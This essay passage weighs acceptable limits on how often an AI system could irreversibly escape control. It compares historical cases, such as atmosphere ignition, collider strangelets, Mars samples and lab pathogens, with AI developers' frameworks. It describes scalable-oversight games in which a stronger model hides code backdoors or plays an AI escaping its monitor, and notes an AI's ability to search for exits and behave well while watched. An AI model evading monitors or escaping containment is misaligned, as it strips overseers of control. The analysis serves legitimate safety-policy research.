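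An essay in Breakthrough Journal also argues that analysts should examine the assumptions behind seemingly precise estimates of catastrophic risk, and the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. It considers extinction the wrong standard for AI safety, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived, and because worrying about far-fetched extinction scenarios can divert attention from more plausible disasters.

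The critics are right that large stakes can hide weak evidence. If reducing the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth more than £1 trillion a year, an analyst can justify almost any expense by guessing that a measure achieves this. But multiplying a large loss by a small probability is reasonable if the analyst doesn't let the size of the loss influence the probability estimate or treat a guess as a measurement.

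A frequency target helps keep judgments about severity separate from estimates of frequency. A regulator considers the severity of extinction when it sets the limit, and engineers then estimate the escape frequency without considering severity again. The engineers may still get the frequency badly wrong, but other people can check their assumptions about each barrier. A target for escape also covers many of the lesser catastrophes that the Breakthrough Journal essay discusses, as long as the regulator compares the target with the limits for smaller death tolls.

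### When does zero tolerance rule out a target?

The objection rules out every target above zero only if extinction is infinitely bad or if every person at risk must consent. Either premise also rules out the alternatives, because a world without advanced AI still carries some risk of extinction and leaves some people worse off without their consent. Neither premise can therefore justify a choice between running a system and refusing to run it.

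The ruin argument requires a frequency that is low and falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk of escape small. Giving humanity's survival priority over everything else requires minimizing the total risk from all causes, which might even require building some AI systems. A reasonable version of the consent argument doesn't determine the acceptable frequency, but it implies that developers shouldn't be the ones to choose it.

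As a precaution, a developer should not run a system that could spread beyond recall until somebody shows that it would do so less often than the limit allows. This is zero tolerance for a particular system at a particular time. Regulators can combine it with a target above zero because it lasts only until that evidence exists.

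## What limits were set for other releases that could not be undone?

People have had to decide about a release that might be irreversible in at least four cases: the first nuclear explosion, new particle colliders, planned missions to bring rocks back from Mars, and laboratories for dangerous pathogens. Only the planners of the Mars missions made a probability limit a formal design requirement.

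### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy they released heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction would spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a Los Alamos National Laboratory report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, summarised several physicists' work on the problem. Such a reaction spreads only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy that escapes because air is so transparent. Wherever the physics was uncertain, the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.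 The margin became small only at extreme temperatures, which only a bomb far larger than any then planned could produce.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but gave no probability. They admitted that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself, and called for more research because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination.

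Arthur Compton, who led another of the project's laboratories during the war, told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview that he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, which appeared in a magazine in 1959. Compton's limit was a single probability for the whole undertaking, not a rate per year or per test. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 deaths on average. The physicist Max Tegmark has since used the term "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of advanced AI.

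There are good reasons to doubt the number. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found nothing in the 1946 report that could be used to derive a probability. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the same article, Buck quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which implies a limit of zero. Later writers have also misquoted the figure. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

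But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that he did say it and thought a risk of that size was borderline. Even so, one interview 14 years later is poor evidence that anyone used the number as a limit in 1945.

The physicists went ahead because they believed ignition could not happen. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets on the end of the world just before the Trinity test in July 1945. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but later, in the 1970s, he wrote that it was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. If he was right, the test would have met any limit above zero.

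### How safe did the colliders have to be?

In 1999 public concern grew about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that smashes gold nuclei together. The main fear was that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. If strangelets can exist, are stable enough and carry a negative charge, one might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

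Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, Busza and colleagues for Brookhaven and Dar and colleagues for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Busza and colleagues thought the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets were enough on their own. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, reports that they called the catastrophe "firmly excluded". Both groups also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and if these collisions made dangerous strangelets often enough, the Moon would no longer exist. Dar and colleagues made a similar argument from how rarely stars explode.

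These arguments gave upper bounds on the risk, which depended heavily on the assumptions. Kent multiplied them by the six billion people then alive:

| Evidence and assumptions | Risk over ten years of operation is below | Average deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, rapid destruction of Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction of Earth | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
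| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The Moon's survival gives only an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent's test is whether people would still go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly as high as the bound. He guessed that most people would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill more than about ten people, so they should also refuse a risk equivalent to 120 deaths.

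The reviewers had not asked what risk would be acceptable. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues bounded the risk at 1 in 10,000 and wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound was 2 in 100 million over ten years. If the risk were that high, there would be an average of one catastrophe in 500 million years, and the Earth would probably be destroyed in that time.

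The bounds were also weaker than they seemed. On the most cautious assumptions, a risk of 1 in 100,000 at RHIC corresponds to an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its history. The Moon would then have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size. An average of three strangelets would reduce that chance to 5 per cent, which raises the bound to about 3 in 100,000.

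#### Kent's own limit

Kent took his starting point from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, whose rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep risks below one in a million per year. He assumed that a typical accident under these rules would kill about five people. If a disaster that kills more people must be rarer in proportion, the limit for killing everyone is

0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

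Kent then included future generations. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, 10¹⁷ people will live in that period. That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² per year. He thought an acceptable risk should be well below whichever of these limits applies.

The first limit amounts to an F-N line with slope 1, but it is about 2,000 times stricter than the British line for industrial sites. Its starting point is open to question, because the Board's main limits apply to each person in the most exposed group. If the same rule were read as a limit on individual risk, it would allow extinction once in a million years, a billion times as often as Kent's figure.

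Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent rejected natural risk as a benchmark and noted that people may be able to deflect asteroids anyway. He accepted that a collider's scientific benefits could justify some risk, but the laboratories would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, and they had told the public that it was negligible.

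Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks about the bounds after Kent criticised them, and said they would not try to decide what bound was acceptable. RHIC started anyway, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised review, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. Dar and colleagues had also studied ALICE, an experiment then planned for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), but considered their own bounds for it inadequate and suggested more research. CERN's 2008 safety review again relied on cosmic rays, which produce more energetic collisions than the LHC does. Both colliders ran for years without a disaster.

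Kent recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk limit before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts with no stake in the experiment. He also thought Brookhaven could have tightened the bounds with more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that even a one-in-a-million chance of error in the safety argument is far from negligible when the possible loss is global.

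### How tightly must a Mars sample be sealed?

Nobody has found life on Mars, but a Martian rock sample might contain some, and if it spread on Earth, nobody could collect it again. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to prevent harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial material. The European Space Agency (ESA) therefore limits the probability that a mission releases even one unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 micrometres or more. Stoll (2026) explains in *2025 ESF MSR study* that this probability may be at most one in a million over the first 100 years after launch from Mars. Spread evenly, that is one in 100 million per year.

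The probability comes from a 1999 NASA letter, which applied it to particles of 0.2 micrometres. NASA wanted a figure that the public and governments already accepted in other fields and that was strict enough to show early what the mission would cost. ESA later asked the European Science Foundation to review the requirement. Its report, *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), kept the probability but lowered the size limit to 0.01 micrometres. Biologists had discovered microbes smaller than 0.2 micrometres, and Martian life might also include something like viruses or the even smaller particles that carry genes between bacteria.

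#### Why one in a million?

The Foundation's 12 experts found the same figure in rules on food, drinking water, chemicals and sterile medical equipment, but hardly any justification for it. The American guideline on sterilising medical equipment calls its choice "strictly arbitrary". The figure goes back to a 1973 notice in which American regulators treated such a risk as essentially zero. Some agencies apply it to the risk of cancer over a lifetime and others to the risk of death each year.

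Aviation regulators, by contrast, started from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed new designs one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults, so they allowed each one once per billion hours. Nobody could follow this method for Mars, because there were no past releases to count.

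The experts therefore called one in a million a "level of assurance" against release, which reduces whatever danger the sample poses, and did not claim that it was an acceptable risk of harm. For a release to cause widespread harm, an organism would have to be in the sample, survive on Earth, multiply, spread, and either cause disease or displace other species. Scientists considered this unlikely but could not calculate how unlikely. If the chance that a release killed everyone were one in 1,000, a mission that met the limit would have a one in a billion chance of causing extinction. For the mission's risk, averaged over the century, to satisfy the British F-N line for industrial sites, the chance that a release killed everyone would have to be below about 1 in 8,300.

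The experts also considered several versions of the precautionary principle. The strictest would forbid the mission unless someone showed that it posed no appreciable risk, which nobody can do, so it would cancel the mission. They preferred a version that required the best available technology at a reasonable cost. But they added the probability limit as a minimum standard, so that if existing technology could not meet it, engineers would have to develop better technology.

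#### How the limit shapes the design

Engineers have to "break the chain of contact" between the two planets, so no uncontained hardware that has touched Mars may return to Earth. They seal the sample in a container and verify the seal. They must also keep dust off the outside of the returning capsule or sterilise it, perhaps by using the heat of re-entry. A tiny meteoroid might puncture the container on the way, so the experts suggested sensors to detect a puncture. Officials can stop the mission at reviews before launch from Earth, before departure from Mars and before committing to re-entry.

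No sensor is reliable enough to confirm directly that the chance of release is below one in a million, so engineers have to combine the low probability that a seal fails with the probability that a leak detector misses the failure, as in the petrol tank calculation. If engineers cannot contain particles of 0.01 micrometres without making the whole system less reliable, independent reviewers may accept the release of one particle of up to 0.05 micrometres. The experts ruled out releasing anything larger under any circumstances.

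After landing, the sample goes into the highest class of biological containment until tests show it is harmless. The experts also called for plans to detect and respond to a release, including one that nobody notices at first. Because a release could affect countries that take no part in the mission, they recommended a forum on the mission's risks and benefits, open to every country.

A 2025 review kept the limit of one in a million. Stoll reports that the review called this figure "a practical convention" and recommended studying whether recent pandemics have changed what the public will accept. If a rover found signs of life before the Mars samples came back, the limit would need to be reconsidered immediately. No spacecraft has yet returned a sample from Mars, so nobody knows whether a real mission can meet the limit.

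### How often do pathogens escape from laboratories?

A Martian sample could spend most of a century in a laboratory on Earth, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus from the Pirbright research site in southern England infected nearby farms, probably through leaking drains. The authorities could still reverse both escapes because they knew the diseases well and noticed the first cases in time. They isolated and vaccinated Parker's contacts in 1978 and slaughtered livestock in 2007.

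The United States estimated the chance that a pathogen would escape when it planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas. The facility was to replace an ageing island laboratory and study diseases such as foot-and-mouth, which spreads rapidly among cattle and pigs. KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess* (2012) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's first assessment put the risk of an escape at 70 per cent over the facility's 50-year life. KBIA, another public radio station, attributes that figure to the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts reviewed the assessment, and reports that an outbreak would cost an estimated $9 billion to $50 billion.

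The Department revised the design and the analysis. A vice president of Kansas State University, which hosts the facility, told KBIA that the new estimate was below 1 per cent, or 0.008 per cent without tornadoes and earthquakes. If these figures also cover 50 years, they correspond to the following rates:

| Estimate | Chance over 50 years | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 70% | once in 42 years |
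| Updated assessment | below 1% | less than once in 5,000 years |
| Updated, without tornadoes and earthquakes | 0.008% | once in 625,000 years |

It is unclear how much of this improvement was real, because both the design and the method of calculation had changed by then. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reviewed the new figures for Congress and praised the update as a substantial improvement, with a more quantitative and transparent analysis. But Lab Manager reports that the reviewers still found deficiencies and thought the Department had described the risks inadequately. According to KCUR, they believed the update appeared to understate the chance of an escape.

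Congress twice withheld construction funds until an independent review was complete, according to the National Research Council, but it did not make construction depend on a maximum probability. Withholding the funds gave the Department a strong reason to improve its analysis, but once a review was complete, the money could become available whether the estimate was 1 per cent or 0.008 per cent. The facility was eventually built.

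Even the lowest estimate is 80 times the total that ESA allows a Mars mission, and ESA's total covers a period twice as long. The laboratory's planners had less reason to demand such a low figure, because they were dealing with known animal diseases. But the comparison suggests the Mars limit may be very hard to meet once a sample is in a building where people work.

### Which case is most like an AI escape?

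| Feared event | Limit | What the figure covers | Main reason for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere ignites | 3 in 1 million, if Buck's account is right | the whole bomb project | physical calculation |
| Strangelet destroys the Earth | none | ten years of RHIC | theory and natural collisions |
| Mars particle gets out | 1 in 1 million | one mission, over 100 years | engineered containment |
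| Animal virus gets out | none | 50 years of one laboratory | engineered containment |

The bomb and the colliders resemble AI in the size of the possible loss, but differ in how their safety could be shown. Konopinski and colleagues compared energy gains with energy losses, and the result held for every bomb of the kind they considered. The collider physicists could point to billions of years of natural collisions. No known law of physics prevents an AI system from escaping, and there is no comparable natural record for AI. Homeland Security Newswire argues that AI researchers should copy the discipline of the bomb scientists, who investigated until the evidence could support a decision. This is good advice, but AI researchers may not find a similarly decisive calculation.

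The Mars requirement is the best model for how to write an escape target. It limits the release itself because nobody can calculate the harm, states the period the limit covers, and treats the contents as dangerous until shown otherwise. However, a mission returns one sealed sample, while AI developers may start a million runs a year, so the same limit would be far too lenient if applied to each run. A rock also cannot influence its container the way an AI might, so engineers can test the seals with harmless material and expect them to work equally well with the real sample.

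Pathogens are the closest match to the hazard of an escaped AI system. They multiply after they get out, people can carry them past the barriers without noticing, and the chance of stopping them falls with every day of delay. Unlike a virus, though, an AI system can search for a way out. If a building has 1,000 possible exits and someone has left one open by mistake, a virus that drifts towards one exit at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping. An AI system that can try the exits one after another will find the open one unless somebody stops it first. It might also behave well while inspectors are watching.

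A dishonest employee trying to smuggle out a virus is a better comparison for an AI trying to escape, because both can look for weak points and hide the attempt. Both assessments of the Kansas laboratory excluded terrorism and other malicious acts, so the 0.008 per cent estimate, even if accurate, would apply only to accidents.

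## What limits have been proposed for AI, and what do developers use?

No AI developer appears to have published how often it would tolerate an irreversible escape. Outside the companies, one prominent researcher has proposed a yearly limit on the chance of extinction, and others have tried to estimate the chance of losing control. Developers and lawmakers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model has certain abilities but do not set an acceptable probability of harm.

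### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his proposed limit for AI on nuclear power. He starts from a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a meltdown. Extinction would be much worse, so he arrives at a limit between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. The stricter end matches Hong Kong's cut-off for hazardous sites.

Both of Russell's steps are open to question. His starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American goal for damage to a reactor core, but his step from meltdown to extinction is lenient. If a meltdown kills 10,000 people, extinction would kill 830,000 times as many, so a criterion line with slope 1 would make the limit for extinction 830,000 times stricter, or about one in 8 trillion per year. Russell makes it only 10 to 100 times stricter, which implies a slope between 0.17 and 0.34.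 No regulator discussed above uses a slope that shallow, except where its line is flat.

If one escape in ten killed everyone, his figure would allow the world one escape in 10 million to 100 million years.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark and his co-authors want developers to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, offers a way to estimate it. The paper gives Compton's figure for the probability of igniting the atmosphere as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

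They model oversight as a game between a trusted model, the Guard, and a usually stronger model that tries to defeat it, the Houdini. Each player has an Elo score, as in chess. If the Houdini's score is D points higher, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11. To lose only one game in a million, it would need a lead of 2,400 points.

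A player's score in a particular game depends on its general ability. The researchers assume that the score stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and becomes flat again once the model has mastered the game. They tested language models on four games:

- *Mafia*: five villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- *Debate*: a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
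- *Backdoor Code*: the Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- *Wargames*: the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. After five rounds, a third model decides whether the AI got out.

In Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. In the other three games it helped the Guard more.

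#### A chain of overseers

A weak Guard may do better with nested oversight, where it checks a slightly stronger model that then becomes the Guard for a still stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage, so it wins ten games out of 11 against an opponent of equal general ability. The system to be overseen is 800 points stronger, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. A Guard that faces this system directly is 400 points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. Splitting the oversight into two equal steps gives each Guard an even chance, so both win 25 per cent of the time. With four steps, each Guard wins 76 per cent of the time, and all four win 33 per cent of the time. A fifth step slightly lowers the chance that every Guard wins,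 because the extra opportunity for failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to find the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first Guard:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

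Even the best result is poor, since a judge who picked a debater at random would be right half the time.

These failure rates are not forecasts of escape. The researchers played only single steps and calculated the failure rates for chains of steps, assuming that the steps are independent and that the straight-line trends continue. They measured general ability by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a website that compares chatbots. They also told the models to deceive. In Wargames, models only described how they would escape, and stronger Houdinis did not win more often. Engels and colleagues consider more realistic tests the most important next step, and expect their method to give a meaningful Compton constant only after such tests.

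#### From a probability to a frequency

The Compton constant p covers one instance of oversight, so it is not yet a frequency. If developers repeat the process at intervals of length τ, and any failure is permanent, people still have control after time t with probability

(1 − p)^(t/τ).

The "control half-life" is the time it takes for the probability that no AI system has escaped to fall to one half. If a new system arrives every month and each has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, the half-life is less than seven months. If the chance is 3 in 100,000, the half-life is about 1,900 years. To keep the escape frequency below one in a million per year, each system's chance of escaping would have to be below about 1 in 12 million.

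Engels and colleagues do not say what value of p would be acceptable, and experts disagree widely about what p is. According to the paper, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it negligible, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a personal guess of 10 to 20 per cent. A 10 per cent chance spread over 20 years is equivalent to about one loss of control every 190 years. Even if only one such loss in ten caused extinction, extinction would be about 50,000 times as frequent as the looser end of Russell's range.

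### Proposals about who should choose

Other proposals concern how to set limits and who should set them. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They report figures from these older industries, such as France's limit for reactor failure, which is ten times stricter than the American one, but propose none for AI. They argue that policymakers should choose an acceptable risk after weighing it against the technology's benefits, ideally through international agreement.

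In all four industries, government agencies define acceptable risk, and companies must prove that they meet the standard. AI developers define acceptable risk themselves and judge whether they meet their own standard, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of normal practice. Their think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, makes a similar case in *AI risk thresholds*, urging countries to agree on international thresholds and set up national regulators for AI.

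Their comparison also shows that strict regulation does not always depend on a numerical limit. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on such limits than the American one does. It requires operators to submit a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Drug regulators weigh each medicine's benefits against its side effects. They can do this because clinical trials measure how often side effects occur, but nobody has comparable data on AI escapes.

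Raman and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity made more specific recommendations. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, covers eight kinds of risk, including model autonomy and deception. They advise developers to aim for good thresholds instead of perfect ones, because data are scarce and capabilities change quickly. This is sensible for harms that people can observe and correct, but a threshold for irreversible escape needs a larger margin for error.

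### Should a risk limit decide?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a system too dangerous, from risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that a system not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do.

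The case for a risk threshold is that it addresses the harm people want to prevent. A model's ability to write malicious code matters only because of the damage that may follow, which also depends on who can use the model and what stops them. Measuring very different dangers on the same scale lets a company compare them and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. A limit chosen in advance is also harder to relax when a launch is approaching.

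Engineers can test whether a model can break out of a simulated network, but not how often it will permanently escape from a real company. If estimates range over several orders of magnitude, a developer can meet almost any limit by choosing convenient assumptions. A precise figure may also reassure people more than it should. Choosing the limit also raises moral questions, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to answer them.

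An invented example shows how a risk limit can help set a capability threshold. Suppose a developer may have one irreversible escape in a million years. Its systems make ten serious attempts to break out each year, and staff fail to recall one in 100 of those that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the escape frequency is

10 × q × 0.01 = 0.1 × q per year.

Meeting the limit requires q to be at most 1 in 100,000. The developer would therefore set the capability threshold where tests suggest that models begin to succeed more often than this. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would need barriers a thousand times more effective to meet the limit.

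The result depends on guesses about attempts and recalls, so it is no more accurate than a direct estimate of risk. Its advantage is that outsiders can examine the guesses long before a model is ready for release. If tests later show that a model has crossed the threshold, the company cannot make it pass just by revising its estimate of the overall risk.

Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds could later determine more directly whether a company may release a system, if risk estimates become reliable enough.

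### What experts think about thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements. They invited 379 people and 166 took part, although not everyone answered every question. Answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The experts clearly rejected leaving the decision to AI companies:

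| Who should set thresholds? | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents gave milder support to the statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers. It averaged 0.62, and 32.2 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. They agreed much more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). A numerical threshold does not guarantee that they can, because an outsider can check a capability test much more easily than an estimate of one escape in a million years.

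Even so, the experts favoured a structure very similar to HSE's three regions. They wanted one limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which developers need not do more (0.91). Between the two, they thought developers should add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90).

The experts were less sure where the limits should come from. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each averaged about 0.6. But the experts thought that other industries' limits might not suit AI (0.82). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, helped run the survey. Its article, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports similar doubts about borrowing limits from aviation and nuclear power.

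The experts mostly shared Koessler and colleagues' caution on the central question of their paper. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (an average of 1.22), but the average was exactly zero for a strict rule that a system over the limit may not be released. They worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and that there is no reliable way to estimate the risks (1.23). People from the private sector were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 against 0.70 for everyone else.

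Schuett and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the results. They did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questionnaire may have implied that they are. The answers also date from well before the containment breaches of 2026, which may have changed some opinions.

### What developers and lawmakers use

Behrens and Özcan reviewed developers' safety frameworks in October 2024 and found no numerical limits based on severity and likelihood. The companies instead described capability levels in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomy. A company tests its models, decides which level they have reached, and applies the safeguards it has assigned to that level.

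Later frameworks kept this approach. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level at which a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. This is close to a threshold for escape, but the framework gives no probability below which the company would consider the danger ruled out. Showing that the probability is below one in a billion would require very different evidence from showing that it is below one in a thousand.

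OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and likewise gives no tolerable frequency. It lists autonomous replication as a subject for further research, without the formal thresholds it sets for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the highest level for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. This changed the model's safeguards but did not stop its release, which began two days later with a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

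Companies may also change what a threshold requires. Anthropic had promised to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and will no longer pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. The decision may be reasonable if a pause would only let a less careful company move ahead, but it can raise the risk Anthropic accepts even if its models' abilities stay the same.

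Some scientists want absolute limits. Schuett and colleagues cite a 2024 statement in which Western and Chinese researchers opposed any AI system that can copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. As a limit on capability, this may already be out of date, since Palisade Research found models that could copy themselves onto deliberately vulnerable machines. A ban on the ability also does not specify how safely developers must confine models that already have it.

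#### Marginal risk

Developers sometimes consider only marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to existing danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The company must first publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

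This reasoning can make sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from another model, refusing to provide it may prevent little harm. It doesn't work for escape, because each developer's risk adds to the others'. If ten developers each have an escape frequency of one in 1,000 per year, an eleventh with the same frequency raises the total from 10 to 11 in 1,000, which is the same increase as if it were the only developer.

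Small increases also accumulate. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10 per cent over the previous one, the last carries about 2.6 times the original risk. A marginal limit therefore needs a fixed baseline, or a separate limit on the total.

#### Verbal ratings and safety cases

Some companies describe the remaining risk in words. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". The report sets out the reasoning, so critics can examine the evidence. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one in 1,000 per year, while another may take it to mean one in a million. Both could agree with Anthropic and still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable.

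A safety case could support a more exact claim. The developer would have to state what it considers safe enough and show with evidence that its system meets that standard. The experts in the survey thought companies should prepare a safety case when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.97). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not yet claim to produce complete ones. Without a stated limit, the developer and its critics could agree on all the evidence in a safety case and still disagree about whether the system is safe enough.

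#### Legal requirements

Stix and colleagues note that recent legal frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic address loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain why these are appropriate. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, defined by a model's capabilities, and a safety margin for uncertainty. Probability estimates are optional. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

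The code therefore requires developers to set and defend a criterion for acceptable risk, but lets them decide how strict it is. Regulators could ask a company to justify a weak criterion, which is an improvement on a voluntary framework. But two signatories could accept very different chances of escape and both comply.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. The law sets no maximum frequency for these incidents. HSE, which also chose 50 deaths as its reference point, specified that such an accident should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

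### Is an unstated limit still a limit?

Developers have several good reasons not to publish a limit on escape frequency. They cannot estimate the frequency reliably, so they could not show that they met the limit. A published limit would also give them an incentive to produce low estimates. After an accident, lawyers could present it as proof that the company had knowingly accepted the danger. A company that set a limit would also be claiming the authority to decide how much risk to impose on everyone, which most of the surveyed experts think it should not have.

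Even when companies don't state limits, they already set them implicitly by deciding whether to develop or release a system, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Behrens and Özcan give an example from the 2024 frameworks. If a model could help a science student create a pathogen, Anthropic's rules required it to stop development, while OpenAI's required it only to withhold the model from release. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was therefore willing to keep such a model on its own computers, where someone might steal it. Neither company stated what chance of theft it would accept.

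Spending decisions also imply limits. Suppose a developer declines to spend £100 million a year on better monitoring. At the British road-safety value of a life, the monitoring would be worth buying if it reduced the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 115 million. The developer is acting as if the reduction were smaller or the lives at risk were worth less. It may never have made the calculation, and its next decision may imply a different figure. An explicit limit would at least expose any such inconsistency.

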